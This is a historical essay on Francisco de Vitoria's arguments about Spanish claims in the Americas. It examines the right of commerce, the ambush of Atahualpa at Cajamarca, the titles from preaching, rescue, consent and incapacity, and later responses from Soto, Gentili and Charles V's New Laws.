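Vitoria counted liberty as a possession, so the same conditions governed captivity. He allowed the enslavement of Muslim women and children because he held that war with pagans never ends. The custom that kept Christians from enslaving one another did not protect the Indians. But Vitoria did not say that war with the Indians was perpetual, and he had earlier described them as people who had never wronged Christians.

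After victory the captor keeps movable goods such as money and clothing, even if they are worth more than his losses, though Vitoria accepted that he must stop once he has had fair satisfaction. Soldiers who loot without orders must give everything back. The victor may hold territory only as compensation, for security or as a punishment that fits the wrong, and must return the rest when the war is over. If the French raid Spanish flocks or burn a single district, the Spaniards may not take the whole of France.

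Vitoria was just as careful about deposing princes. He held that a just cause for war does not always justify deposing a lawful ruler, and that doing so without sufficient cause would be "utterly savage and inhumane". The wrongs must be many and grave, or the victor must have no other way to be secure. A prince who fought an unjust war in good faith, after consulting learned and upright men, has committed no fault, so the victor may recover losses and expenses from him but may not punish him.

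An Indian ruler who had consulted his elders before closing his harbour would seem to qualify for this protection. It might not have helped him much, since paying the expenses of an army from across the Atlantic could be ruinous. In January Vitoria had been more generous to frightened Indians, saying that the Spaniards could not take their property at all. He did not explain how the two rules fit together.

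### A port and a fleet

An invented case shows how much the justice of a war over refused trade depends on particular facts. Merchants from several neighbouring peoples trade at a port. Ten foreign ships with cannon anchor outside it, and their captain asks to land and buy cotton. The ruler, who lets in everyone else, refuses.

The captain may send someone to explain that he means no harm, but he may not attack. The ruler has reason to fear ten armed ships, so his refusal need not come from hatred of foreigners. If the townspeople attack a landing party, its men may defend themselves, and they may fortify their position if they cannot otherwise be safe, but they may not take the town.

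Suppose instead that the visitor is a single merchant ship without cannon. The ruler has much less reason to be afraid, and if he has no other reason to refuse trade, Vitoria would say that he has wronged the merchants. The captain must still try persuasion and cannot declare war. His king would have to examine the matter and decide whether to go to war over a lost cargo of cotton, and he should decide against it, because a slight wrong does not justify war.

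Suppose the ten ships return, and the ruler has learned that they burnt a town further down the coast. This fleet has done harm, so it has no right to land, and refusing it wrongs nobody. If another fleet in fact burnt the town, the ruler's mistake excuses him, provided he could not reasonably have found out the truth.

For Vitoria, a ruler who closes a port to all foreigners without cause still wrongs them, because most of his proofs of the right to travel do not depend on how the host treats others. A fleet turned away from such a port could not complain that the ruler had singled it out, and for Molina that would have settled the matter in the ruler's favour.

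If the ruler opened the port but the growers declined to sell their cotton, no one did wrong, because the right to trade bound princes and not sellers.

If merchants come ashore unarmed and trade peacefully for a year, and the ruler then has them killed and keeps their cargo, he commits a grave wrong that he cannot blame on fear of their weapons. After hearing advice, the merchants' king may go to war, recover the cargo and the cost of the expedition, and punish those responsible. He may perhaps keep a fortress, but not the country. He could depose the ruler only if the ruler went on attacking, so that nothing else would bring peace.

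Under these rules, a ruler who only refused to trade would keep his throne. Conquest could be considered only after a massacre of peaceful guests, and even then the Spanish king would need to show a continuing danger.

### Cajamarca, November 1532

Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca ruler Atahualpa is the best-known test of these rules, and Vitoria judged it himself. Francisco's brother Hernando, one of his officers, took part in the capture and described it about a year later to royal judges in the Caribbean, in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. He had every reason to present it favourably.

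The Spaniards founded a town near the coast and assigned the Indians of the district to its settlers. Francisco then marched inland with sixty horsemen and ninety foot soldiers. When he wanted news of Atahualpa, his men tortured some Indians, who said that the Inca was waiting in the mountains to fight. But nobody opposed the Spaniards in the passes, where Hernando thought an army could easily have stopped them. Atahualpa's messengers met them with food and offers of friendship.

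Atahualpa had just won a war against his brother for the Inca empire and was camped with his army outside the town of Cajamarca. Hernando visited him there and invited him to meet Francisco, whom he called the governor. Atahualpa said that a coastal chief had told him the Spaniards were bad people and poor fighters. Hernando boasted that ten horsemen would be enough to conquer the whole country, and Atahualpa smiled "like a man who did not think so much of us".

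The next day, 16 November, Atahualpa set out but stopped short of the town. Francisco urged him to come on, saying he was waiting to have supper with him. Atahualpa sent word that he would come unarmed, and left his armed men behind. Hernando Pizarro counted five or six thousand people with him, carrying only small darts and slings under their shirts. Francisco had hidden his troops, mounted and armed, in three halls around the square. A friar came out, showed Atahualpa a book and told him it contained the things of God. Atahualpa threw it to the ground and said he would not leave until the Spaniards had restored everything they had taken in his land. He stood up in his litter and spoke to his people, and Hernando heard murmurs and calls to the armed men.

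The friar reported that there was no time to lose. The artillery fired the signal Hernando had arranged, and the Spaniards charged. They killed the litter-bearers and the chiefs around Atahualpa, and defeated the rest "without danger to any Christian". The only Spanish wound Hernando mentions is a cut on Francisco's hand, which another Spaniard gave him while he was protecting the captive Atahualpa. Modern estimates put the Inca dead at two or three thousand.

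According to Brown University's library note on the *Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*, which Pizarro's secretary Francisco Xérez published in 1534, Atahualpa dropped the book and Pizarro then signalled to his men, who leapt from hiding. The two accounts differ on whether Atahualpa threw or dropped the book, but they agree on the ambush.

The next morning the Spaniards took 40,000 castellanos of gold (roughly 180 kilograms) and about a tonne of silver from the Inca camp. Atahualpa then offered, as ransom, to fill a room about 35 feet long and 17 or 18 feet wide with gold, up to a white line at one and a half times the height of a man. While he was collecting it, Hernando Pizarro took another 85,000 castellanos from the temple town of Pachacamac and met a convoy bringing 500,000 pesos of gold to Cajamarca. Francisco Pizarro had Atahualpa put to death in July 1533.

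Judging by Hernando Pizarro's own account, the Spaniards had no just cause for war. Nobody had asked Atahualpa to trade, so he had not refused. He had let the Spaniards travel through his country, fed them and agreed to meet them. Francisco told the survivors that he had acted because of Atahualpa's pride, which wronged no one. He also told Atahualpa that the emperor was lord of the whole world and owned all its lands, which is the first of the titles that Vitoria rejected.

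A defender of the Pizarros could argue that they struck first in self-defence. They were few, an army was camped nearby, and Hernando had heard that Atahualpa's messengers were warning Indian servants to run away before an attack. Atahualpa may well have meant to capture the Spaniards. He later said one of his captains had assured him that two hundred Indians could defeat them all. Fear is therefore also a doubtful excuse for Atahualpa, who seems to have despised the Spaniards more than he feared them.

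Atahualpa did not need an excuse, because he had not attacked. Vitoria allowed a private person to use force at the moment of danger and said that nobody should be killed for a fault not yet committed. The Spaniards had made their plan before Atahualpa entered the square, they invited him into it, and they went on killing people who were running away. Even if the first shot had been defensive, the pursuit and plunder would have exceeded Vitoria's limits on defence.

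More than four years before the lectures, Miguel de Arcos, Vitoria's superior in the Dominican order, asked him about "compositions" in Peru, settlements that let a man who held ill-gotten goods clear his conscience by paying over part of them. Pagden (1991), in *Four Letters on Political Matters*, dates Vitoria's reply to 8 November 1534 and reports that he advised having nothing to do with the matter.

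In the letter Vitoria wrote that the very mention of the Indies made his blood run cold. He took for granted that the emperor could conquer them. He objected that, from what men who had been at Cajamarca told him, neither Atahualpa nor his people had done the Christians any wrong or given them any ground for war. Some defended the soldiers by saying they only had to obey their captain. Vitoria accepted this defense for those who had not known the war was for robbery, which is close to the rule he later gave in June for men with no place in the council.

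If the war was unjust, the Spaniards had no right to the spoils or the ransom. Pedro Sancho, another of Francisco Pizarro's secretaries, records in the *Relation of the events that took place during the conquest and pacification* that the conquerors sent a fifth of the gold and silver to Charles V. In the June lecture Vitoria said that a man who fights an unjust war in ignorance must, when he learns the truth, return whatever he has not yet used up. He compared such a man to a guest at a thief's banquet, who has to repay at most what the dinner would have cost him at home. Vitoria did not apply this rule to Charles, but it seems to imply that once Charles was convinced the war was unjust, he owed whatever remained of his fifth.

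### The prince as his own judge

The facts at Cajamarca were so bad that even a participant's account is enough to show the attack was unjust under these rules. The rules work less well when the conqueror can give a more plausible justification, because he is also the one who applies them.

Vitoria saw the difficulty in letting a prince judge his own case. He wrote that if there were a competent judge over both sides, that judge would make the wrongdoer return what he had taken and pay for the war. Because there was none, the injured prince became "as it were his own judge". Vitoria did not give private persons this power. A man may defend his purse while a thief is taking it, but if he lets time go by he must leave its recovery to a magistrate. States had no magistrate above them, and Vitoria thought the world would be miserable if robbers and oppressors could do as they liked. That is a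 serious argument for letting someone act, but it does not ensure that the prince who acts has really suffered a wrong.

The right of commerce makes this worse, because it lets a prince find a wrong where there has been no violence. Both sides can see that an army has burned a town, but whether a closed harbour is an injury depends on the host's reasons, which the visitor's king judges. Vitoria warned against imaginary causes of war, but a king could cite a real refusal without inventing anything.

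As a safeguard, Vitoria wanted princes to hear the opponents of a war, but Charles objected that same year to such discussions. In the 1534 letter, Vitoria had already written that people accused critics of the conquest of defying the pope or condemning the emperor, and he admitted that he tried to avoid such quarrels.

The Indians had no place in this consultation. In the first step, the Spaniards explain themselves and the Indians agree or refuse. Vitoria did not say what should happen if an Indian gave a good answer. The June rule about hearing opponents could be read to include an enemy's envoys, but Vitoria told the prince to consult "the good and wise", who would again be Spaniards.

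Vitoria required a prince who doubted his own title to give "a quiet hearing" to the other side, even if he was in peaceful possession. Before the conquest this duty fell on the Indian rulers, as the possessors, and afterwards on Charles V. But under the same rule, a lawful possessor could keep what he held for as long as the doubt reasonably lasted. This had protected the Indians while they held their land, and once Spain held it, Charles's advisers could argue that it protected him. They would have had to show that he had acquired the land lawfully, but they would also have judged that question themselves.

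At Cajamarca, Atahualpa told a friar that the Spaniards must restore what they had taken. He was alleging a wrong received, the only cause for which Vitoria thought a ruler could go to war. The friar went back to the governor and told him what was happening in the square.

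## Preaching, rescue, consent and incapacity as grounds for rule

Vitoria condemned the attack on Atahualpa at Cajamarca, which came after a friar had gone there to speak about God. But Vitoria also held that Christians had a right to preach in the Indies, and that Indians who stopped them could give Spain a just cause for war. This was the second ground for Spanish rule that he thought might be valid, after the right to travel and trade. He then discussed five more, and ended with an eighth that he would neither affirm nor condemn.

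### Preaching the Gospel

Vitoria gave five reasons why Christians may preach in any country:

- Christ told his followers to preach the Gospel to every creature.
- People who may travel and trade in a country may also teach the truth to anyone there who is willing to listen.
- The Indians could not be saved if nobody brought them the Christian message.
- Natural law requires people to correct a brother who has gone wrong.
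- The Indians are the Christians' neighbours, and God has made everyone responsible for his neighbour.

Most of these arguments explain why a Christian would want to preach, or even has a duty to, but they do not show that an Indian ruler must let him. A patient can turn away a doctor who feels obliged to offer treatment. Only the argument from travel and trade starts from a duty the host already has to the visitor, and it is no stronger than Vitoria's case for a right to travel.

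Pagden concludes that Vitoria's right to preach, like his right to travel, should have bound Europeans as well as Indians, so Spain would have had to admit Muslim missionaries. Allemann disagrees in *Empire and the Right to Preach the Gospel*, arguing that the Salamanca theologians meant only a right to spread Christianity. Vitoria's reasons support Allemann, since nearly all of them assume that what the preacher teaches is true. But an Indian ruler who doubted Christianity would then have had little reason to accept the right.

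Vitoria repeated that Indians who let the friars preach freely do the Spaniards no wrong, whether or not they convert, and so give no cause for war. But he thought that stopping the friars wrongs both the preachers, who have a right to speak, and the Indians who might have listened, because no prince may obstruct his subjects' welfare. He also counted killing, punishing or threatening converts as obstruction.

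In such a case the Spaniards must first reason with the Indians. If that fails, they may preach against the Indians' will, and may if necessary fight until they can preach in safety. If there is no other way to continue the work, they may take territory and replace the rulers. But they must go no further than necessary, and must put the Indians' good before their own gain.

Vitoria did not say clearly what should happen when nobody wants to listen. In his ordinary lectures of 1534–5, he said that the king of Spain had no more power over unbelievers outside his realm than Vitoria had over his fellow citizens, whom he could not force to hear mass. This suggests that a village may refuse to listen to a friar. But in *De Indis* he allowed force whether "their lords or the populace" prevented preaching. On that view, a whole people who agreed to keep friars out would wrong the preachers, even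 though nobody who wanted to listen had been stopped.

Vitoria also quoted Saint Paul's remark that what is lawful is not always expedient, and warned that "wars and massacres and spoliations" might hinder the conversion of the Indians. If they did, the Spaniards had to give up force and find another way to spread the Gospel. He did not doubt that the Spaniards had needed force to continue their work there, but he feared they had gone beyond what human and divine law allow. He therefore accepted some of the past fighting, but did not say which.

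Some clergy in America had fewer scruples. In 1531 a church meeting in Mexico City asked several of them about the war Nuño de Guzmán was fighting against the Indians of Michoacán, Colima and Pánuco. According to Egío's *La consolidación del estatuto teológico-político del pagano amerindio* (2015), most approved, although people were already talking about Guzmán's abuses. Three Franciscans thought the war was a lesser evil needed to root out idolatry. Two Dominicans, at least one of whom had studied at Salamanca, replied that the pope could take dominion from pagans who broke natural law, injured Christians or did not consent to preaching.

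### Closing the Indies to other Christians

Vitoria held that any Christian could preach in the Indies, but that the pope could give the task to the Spaniards and forbid it to everyone else. The pope could also forbid other Christians to trade there if this helped to spread the faith. Vitoria thought it would, because Christians arriving from many countries would quarrel and disturb the work of conversion.

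This conflicts with his own right of commerce, under which a harmless French merchant had as much right as a Spaniard to buy gold in Mexico unless there was some cause to stop him.

Vitoria could have answered that the pope had a reason for the ban, and that it restrained only Christians, over whom he had authority. But the ban would also deprive Indian sellers of their French buyers, and Vitoria had denied that the pope had any worldly power over the Indians. If the risk of quarrels among foreigners justified the pope in closing a country to them, it should also have justified the country's own ruler, who would have to live with the fighting, but Vitoria did not offer Indian rulers this defence.

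### Soto and the right not to listen

Domingo de Soto discussed the right to preach in *De dominio* (1535), four years before Vitoria's lecture. He said that Christ had given Christians a right to preach all over the world, and therefore a right to defend themselves against anyone who stopped them. He also asked by what right Spain held its new overseas empire and answered that he did not know, though he added that he did not mean to condemn everything the Spaniards had done. Egío cites the view of Soto's modern editor, Jaime Brufau Prats, that this passage was the basis for Vitoria's title. But Brufau Prats reads Soto as holding that missionaries may not force anyone to listen or take away anyone's liberty.

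Bartolomé Carranza, a friend of Soto's who held the chief chair of theology at Valladolid, argued in 1540 that if a whole commonwealth agreed that it did not want to hear about another faith, nobody could compel it to listen, "because they have their own laws and do not want others". He admitted that this went against Aquinas, who held that nobody may force unbelievers to believe, but that Christians may use force to stop them from hindering the faith.

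Melchor Cano agreed with Carranza in 1546 that, in principle, a people that refused to listen to preaching was protected from war, but he thought the case would hardly ever arise. Some of the people would probably want to listen, and tyrants would be preventing them. Christians could then go to war, "not by reason of the gospel, but in order to defend the innocent". This argument is hard to refute, because in any large population somebody is likely to be curious about a new religion. Cano's assumption therefore removed most of the protection. He did not explain how an outsider could find out, before attacking, whether anyone wanted to listen.

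Soto returned to the subject late in life. In a 1554 lecture he said that Christians had no power to punish unbelievers for idolatry. In a commentary published between 1558 and 1560, he wrote that natural law allows anyone to teach the Gospel to others and try to persuade them of it. If someone uses violence to stop the preacher, Christians may resist, even with arms, but they may not force people to listen. Soto also reinterpreted the papal grant of 1493. He said the pope had not given Ferdinand and Isabella dominion over the Indies, and could not have done so, but had only given them the task of sending learned and honest men there to teach the faith.

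Soto held that the Spaniards could rightly use arms to protect a friar from attack, but not to make the Indians listen to him. He named only two ways the Spaniards could have gained a right to rule: the Indians freely becoming Christians and choosing the Spanish monarchs as their own, or the Indians abandoning the faith after accepting it.

The second of these was dangerous, because the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo had already argued that all the Indians had once been Christians. In his history of the Indies (1535), he claimed that preachers had brought the Gospel to America in the time of the apostles and that the Indians had since forgotten it, so they could not plead ignorance. Egío thinks Oviedo deliberately blurred the difference between pagans and heretics. Vitoria contradicted Oviedo's theory by holding that the Indians' ignorance of Christ was invincible.

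Alonso de la Vera Cruz, another former student at Salamanca, became professor of theology at the new University of Mexico in 1553. He went further than Vitoria, holding that the pope could punish, depose or make war on a king who prevented him from spreading the faith, as far as was needed to remove the obstacle.

Allemann argues that historians have underestimated how far all these theologians supported the empire. Historians who study the theologians' arguments about Roman law and the emperor's lordship tend to conclude that the theologians were critics of the empire. But by accepting a right to preach, Allemann argues, the theologians turned their belief in the truth of Christianity into a natural right, which Spain could then enforce by war. Once the Indians had joined the Church, the Spaniards would have rightful authority over them.

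This describes Vitoria and Cano well, since both allowed war against rulers who kept preachers from willing listeners. It fits Soto less well. Allemann notes that Soto avoided linking preaching to a right of war, as Cano had done, and did not claim the pope could depose Indian princes. Soto also required the converts to choose the Spanish king freely, and protecting a friar with soldiers would not amount to that consent. But Allemann is right that Soto left a gap. A people could hardly keep missionaries out without using or threatening force, and Soto let Christians meet force with force.

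### Converts and a Christian ruler

The third title protected Indians who had become Christians. If their princes used force or fear to make them return to idolatry, the Spaniards could go to war once other methods had failed, and could sometimes depose the prince. Vitoria based this on friendship as well as religion, because the converts had become allies of the Christians. A prince who merely disliked his subjects' new religion gave no cause for war.

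Under Vitoria's fourth title, if a large part of a people had become Christian, the pope could remove their unbelieving rulers for a reasonable cause and give them a Christian prince, whether or not they asked for one. The fear that converts would lapse under an unbelieving king was cause enough, even without persecution. Vitoria noted that the Church could free Christian slaves from unbelieving masters, and a Christian wife from an unbelieving husband who persecuted her for her faith. He thought it could free Christian subjects in the same way, so long as this caused no scandal.

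Here the pope regained some of the power over Indian princes that Vitoria had denied him when he rejected the papal grant. Vitoria could say that the pope was acting for the converts, who belonged to the Church. But the deposed ruler did not belong to it, and neither did the unconverted subjects who now had a foreign king. Vitoria did not say how many converts made up a "large part".

He also held that it did not matter whether the Spaniards had converted the Indians lawfully or by "threats or fear or other improper procedure", so long as they really were Christians. Earlier he had said that war can only make people pretend to believe. Both can be true if some who pretended at first, or their children, later came to believe. But then a conqueror who baptised people by force could, after some years, give the pope a reason to make the conquest permanent.

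Carranza also accepted that protecting converts gave Spain a reason to stay. He had denied that Spain could make a united people listen to a sermon, but he wrote that many Indians had received the faith unjustly and that the pope must entrust them to a Christian prince so that they would not go back to unbelief.

### Rescue from tyranny and human sacrifice

The fifth title arises when innocent people are killed by Indian rulers or under their laws, whether for sacrifice or to be eaten. Vitoria held that anyone may defend the innocent from an unjust death, and that this is especially the business of princes, who do not need the pope's permission. The Spaniards need not wait until a victim is on the way to the altar, but may compel a people to give up the practice. If the people refuse, the Spaniards may go to war. They may change the rulers only if they cannot otherwise end the killing.

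Vitoria had rejected war as a punishment for sins against nature, but here he conceded that its supporters had reached a sound conclusion in this one kind of case, because these practices injure other people. In an earlier lecture he had argued that cannibalism was wrong because it did injustice to others and because all civilised nations abhorred it.

Vitoria added that it made no difference if all the Indians approved of the sacrifices and did not want the Spaniards to defend them, because nobody has the right to hand himself or his children over to death. This argument is persuasive for children but less so for willing adults, because it assumes that a person's life is not his to give. Most Christians of the time believed this, but the Mexica might not have.

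Rescue was one of the main issues in 1550, when Charles V called theologians and royal councillors to Valladolid to hear whether Spain could lawfully make war on the Indians before preaching to them. The meeting continued in 1551. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar from Córdoba, argued that it could, and Las Casas argued that it could not. Soto was one of the judges and wrote a summary of the debate, which Las Casas had printed in 1552. Sepúlveda gave four reasons for war:

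1. The Indians had committed grave sins, above all idolatry.
2. They were barbarous by nature and ought to serve more civilised people.
3. Conquest would make it easier to preach to them.
4. War would save the innocent people whom they sacrificed and ate.

Vitoria had rejected the first reason and accepted the third only where someone was obstructing the preachers. But he had accepted the rescue of victims, so Las Casas had to answer it differently. Las Casas agreed that the innocent deserve protection but argued that a rescuer must choose the lesser evil. A war would kill far more innocent people than the priests did, and would make the survivors hate Christianity. He also argued that the Indians' mistake was understandable, because people naturally want to offer God the best thing they have, and without the Christian faith they might well conclude that this is a human life.

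Sepúlveda and Las Casas also disagreed about how many people were sacrificed in New Spain. Sepúlveda put the number at more than twenty thousand a year, while Las Casas denied that there had been even fifty. Nobody at Valladolid could check either figure. If Sepúlveda was right, a short war might have killed fewer people than a few years of sacrifices. Even then, under Vitoria's rules about proportion, the Spaniards would have had to show that persuasion could not stop the killing, and that a war would kill few people and end the sacrifices.

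The judges never issued a joint verdict. The Crown had already refused Sepúlveda a licence to print his defence of the conquest. Grant (2019), in *Francisco de Vitoria and Alberico Gentili*, says that one reason for the refusal was his claim that the Indians were less than real human beings, and that the work had little influence in its day.

### Gentili's war against "brutes"

Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught Roman law at Oxford, discussed the conquest in *De iure belli* ("On the law of war", 1598). At first he was stricter with the Spaniards than Vitoria had been. He agreed that religion gave them no cause for war, that the Americas had not been vacant, and that the Spaniards had a right to trade, which they could enforce by war. But he denied that such a war could give them a title to rule, and he thought they had wanted dominion rather than commerce. He allowed a people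 to ban particular goods it thought harmful or impious, and said that strangers had no licence to change its customs.

Gentili also limited the right of rescue. He accepted a duty to defend the innocent but did not want any ruler to supervise another. He therefore allowed a foreign prince to help another prince's subjects only when so many were in revolt that they counted as a public party to the dispute. By that rule, the Spaniards could not have intervened to save a few victims of an undisputed Aztec emperor.

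But at the end of the first book, Gentili approved of the Spanish war because the Indians, he said, practised "abominable lewdness" with animals and killed people to eat them. He held that these acts were contrary to human nature and that war on people who committed them was war "as against brutes". He called it a war to avenge the nature that all human beings share.

Grant explains that Gentili counted the Indians among pirates, brigands and atheists, people who by their own fault had put themselves outside the association of the human race. Unlike Sepúlveda, he did not mean that they were naturally inferior. Vitoria had thought that ignorance, which teaching could correct, often excused the Indians. Gentili thought that natural law was inborn, so he could not excuse them on that ground.

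The two theories also differ on when the war must stop. Vitoria's rescuer has no further cause once the killing has ended and he has made sure that it will not start again. Gentili's avenger is punishing people who have no rights under the laws of war, so Gentili's argument sets no point at which the war must end. Gentili relied on reports from America, much as Sepúlveda had, and condemned the peoples of a whole continent for acts that the reports attributed to some of them.

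### A free choice by the majority

Vitoria had rejected the Indians' actual submission to the king of Spain because they had submitted out of fear and ignorance. Under his sixth title, a submission would be valid if the Indians knew that the Spaniards governed prudently and humanely, and if both rulers and people accepted the king of their own accord. A majority could bind the rest, he argued, because a state that needed everyone's consent could never do anything for the common good. He cited the Franks, who deposed King Childeric and replaced him with Pepin, Charlemagne's father, with the approval of Pope Zacharias.

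He then applied majority rule to religion. If most people in a city or province were Christians, they could choose a Christian prince for the whole state in the interests of the faith, against the wishes of the others and even if this meant removing an unbelieving ruler. This does not fit his requirement that rulers and people both agree. It also conflicts with his earlier lecture on civil power, in which, according to Grant, he taught that a commonwealth has no right to abolish a ruler's power once it has established it. Vitoria may have thought that protecting the faith was an exception, since he had said that a people could not take a new lord "without other reasonable cause".

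Free choice leaves more of the decision to the Indians than the other titles do, and it is close to the first of the two ways Soto thought Spain could have gained a right to rule. But the massacres and plunder that Vitoria himself reported counted against it, because people who had seen them were unlikely to choose the Spanish king out of admiration for his government. Vitoria also did not explain how anyone would discover what the majority wanted in a province with no assembly or vote.

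### Tlaxcala and the cause of allies

The seventh title concerned wars between Indian peoples. Vitoria held that a wronged people could ask the Spaniards for help and share the rewards of victory with them. His example was Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by the Aztec empire. Its soldiers fought Hernán Cortés before joining him, and they took part in the siege that took the Aztec capital in 1521. Vitoria had heard that the Tlaxcalans made an agreement with the Spaniards to fight the Mexica, the people of that city, and to let the Spaniards have whatever fell to them under the law of war.

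The ally must have a just cause, or the Spaniards would be joining in a wrong. Vitoria did not examine what the Mexica had done to Tlaxcala, and wrote only that the Tlaxcalans "are said" to have made the agreement. Even if their cause was good, it gave the Spaniards a claim only against the Mexica and others who had wronged Tlaxcala, not against Tlaxcala itself or the Incas. The Tlaxcalans were also entitled to a share of what they had helped win, which might have included land and authority.

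Vitoria added that the Romans had often extended their empire by defending their allies, and that Augustine and Aquinas had accepted that empire as lawful. Allemann contrasts him with Soto, who thought the Roman empire gave Spain no claim in the Indies. The Roman precedent should have made Vitoria cautious. A strong state can usually find a weaker one with a grievance against its neighbour, and if it may take territory each time it helps, it has a reason to look for grievances. Vitoria had warned against imaginary causes of war when he discussed trade, but he did not repeat the warning here.

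### Government for the Indians' own good

Vitoria was least sure about the last title, which rested on the Indians' supposed incapacity. "I dare not affirm it at all," he said, "nor do I entirely condemn it." According to this argument, the Indians had some intelligence, but so little that they could not run a proper state. The king of Spain might therefore govern them for their own benefit, appointing officials for their towns and perhaps new lords.

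Vitoria supported the argument with an imaginary case. If all the adults in the Indies died and only children were left, the Spanish monarchs would be justified in taking charge of them until they grew up. If the adults were as dull as travellers claimed, it seemed the Spaniards could take charge of them too.

Much of what he said here contradicts his earlier proof that the Indians had the use of reason:

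| Subject | When proving that the Indians had reason | When discussing incapacity |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Orderly states, with magistrates and overlords | Unfit to found or run a lawful state; no proper magistrates |
| Law | They have laws | They have no proper laws |
| Family | Definite forms of marriage | Unable to control even their family affairs |
| Work | Workshops and a system of exchange | No artisans and no careful agriculture |

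One explanation is that Vitoria was reporting other people's opinion in the second passage. He wrote that "it might be maintained", and referred to what people who had lived among the Indians said of them. Egío suggests that Vitoria suspended judgement because he had no first-hand information and had heard contradictory reports, although he leaned towards temporary, fatherly rule. But Vitoria made some of the harshest statements in his own voice, saying that the Indians' food was hardly better than that of wild beasts, and that they were all of the type Aristotle called slaves by nature, "and so they may in part be governed as slaves are".

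Both passages can be true only if the Indians were like children with a guardian, as in Vitoria's reading of Aristotle's natural slave. But the new title would allow Spain to replace Indian rulers, and a guardian does not usually give his ward's estate a new master. The title also required all the Indians to be deficient, but Vitoria had argued earlier that God and nature would not leave a whole people without the use of its reason. If that argument was sound, the conditions for this title could never be met.

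He set one condition, that Spain must act for the Indians' welfare "and not merely for the profit of the Spaniards", and he said the danger to the soul lay there. An encomendero who lived off Indian labour would have had trouble meeting this condition. But the Spaniards would decide what was good for the Indians and whether they had become capable of ruling themselves. Unlike a child's guardianship, the Indians' would not end at a set age. Grant sees in this title an early form of the protectionist doctrines by which later colonial powers claimed to know what was best for the peoples they ruled.

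### If no title held

Vitoria ended the lecture with an objection about money. If none of the titles was good, because the Indians had neither given cause for war nor wanted Spanish rulers, it seemed that all travel to and trade with the Indies would have to stop. This would cost the Spaniards a great deal and hurt the royal treasury, which he called "a thing intolerable". He gave three answers.

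Vitoria's first two points were that trade did not depend on conquest and that the Crown could probably maintain its revenue by taxing gold and silver. On these two points alone, a Spanish king could have followed Vitoria's rules at little cost by withdrawing his governors and keeping his merchants and his fifth of the gold.

In the third answer Vitoria said that so many Indians had become Christians that it would be "neither expedient nor lawful" for the king to give up the administration of the country entirely. The king's duty to protect the converts could therefore oblige him to stay in the Indies even if Spain had never had a good title to them.

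The argument has some force, because converts might suffer at the hands of their neighbours once the Spaniards had gone, and a ruler who has put people in danger should not simply abandon them. But Vitoria taught elsewhere that a man who holds what is not his must give it back, and he did not explain why this rule should not apply to a kingdom. The words "wash his hands entirely" would allow the king to restore the Indian princes and keep only a few officials to protect the Christians, but Vitoria did not describe such an arrangement. Each new baptism also gave the king another reason to stay, and Vitoria did not say when the converts would be safe enough for the Spaniards to leave.

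## Who used the right of commerce, from Charles V to the Opium War

Vitoria had offered Charles V a possible claim to the Indies that did not depend on the pope, but Charles did not take it up and told the Dominicans at Salamanca to stop discussing the subject. Colonists in the Philippines, a Dutch trading company and English investors later made the most use of the right of commerce.

### The emperor's letter

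On 10 November 1539, ten months after the first lecture, Charles wrote to the prior of San Esteban, the Dominican house where Vitoria lived. He had heard that some of its masters were discussing "the right we have over the Indies" in their sermons and lectures. According to Allemann, Charles ordered them never again to preach, dispute or publish on it without his express permission. Charles named nobody in the letter, but Allemann thinks he had Vitoria in mind.

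Charles did not ask which titles the friars had rejected and which they had accepted. He had little reason to welcome even the ones Vitoria thought might be good. The papal grant gave Spain everything west of a line at once, whereas the right of commerce gave it nothing until a particular people had wronged Spaniards, which the Crown would have had to show for each province it held. The Crown kept the grant even though a pope with power over distant kingdoms might claim it over nearer ones. Pagden writes that Ferdinand's successors were uneasy about this because they faced less manageable popes than Alexander VI.

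The ban did not last long. Carranza lectured on the subject at Valladolid in 1540, and Cano returned to it in 1546. Vitoria also kept the emperor's favour. Charles later wanted him as one of his ambassadors to the Council of Trent, the Church assembly that opened in 1545, but Vitoria was too ill to go.

### The New Laws of 1542

Three years after the letter, Charles issued the New Laws, which gave the conquerors' critics much of what they wanted. The laws forbade Spaniards to enslave Indians for any reason, including war and rebellion. They also forbade new encomiendas and returned existing ones to the Crown when the holder died. Explorers needed a licence and could take goods from the Indians only by barter.

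The rule about barter fits Vitoria's view that Spaniards could trade in the Indies without ruling them. But he allowed the victors in a just war to take captives, so the drafters went beyond *De Indis* when they banned slavery.

The evidence for Las Casas's influence is much better than the evidence for Vitoria's. Las Casas returned to Spain in 1540 and lobbied Charles and his councillors while they were preparing the laws. The evidence for Vitoria is mainly that the court often asked Salamanca for advice. Duve and colleagues report that the emperor repeatedly consulted its scholars on pressing questions. In 1541 Vitoria and his colleagues gave an opinion on the baptism of adult Indians. This shows that the court still valued his judgement after the letter of 1539, but it does not connect him with the rules on slavery or encomiendas.

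The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius wrote in *The Free Sea* (1609; English edition of 2004) that Spain's council and theologians, "chiefly the Dominicans", had often decreed that the Americans should be converted by preaching and not by war, and should get back the liberty they had lost. He reported this as hearsay, citing the preface to a history of a Portuguese king. He did not name the Dominicans he meant, who could have included Las Casas as well as Vitoria.

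Colonists resisted the New Laws. In Peru, Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco's brothers, led a revolt, and his army killed the viceroy in 1546. Charles had already withdrawn the rule that ended encomiendas at the holder's death. He kept the ban on enslaving Indians, though colonists went on finding exceptions to it.

### From "conquest" to "pacification"

In July 1573 Charles's son Philip II issued ordinances on new discoveries and settlements. He ordered officials to speak of "pacification" instead of conquest, because the word "conquest" might give people an excuse to use force on the Indians. Tyler published the ordinances in English for the first time, in the same series as his edition of Vitoria.

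The methods changed along with the word. Explorers were not to make war, or to help one group of Indians against another. The second prohibition ruled out Vitoria's title from the cause of allies, which he had used to explain Spain's partnership with Tlaxcala. Settlers were to win the Indians over with gifts, barter and friendly dealings with their leaders. If the Indians objected to a new town, the settlers had to explain several times that they meant no harm and would not take their land. If the Indians still objected, the settlers could build anyway, doing only as much damage as their own protection required.

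This sequence resembles Vitoria's first three steps, from persuasion through self-defence to forts. But Vitoria made the right to stay depend on doing no harm, and assumed that foreigners who settled would share the burdens of the place. Under the ordinances, an Indian ruler could make the newcomers explain themselves but could not send them away. They founded a Spanish town under a Spanish governor, who could reward his men with encomiendas.

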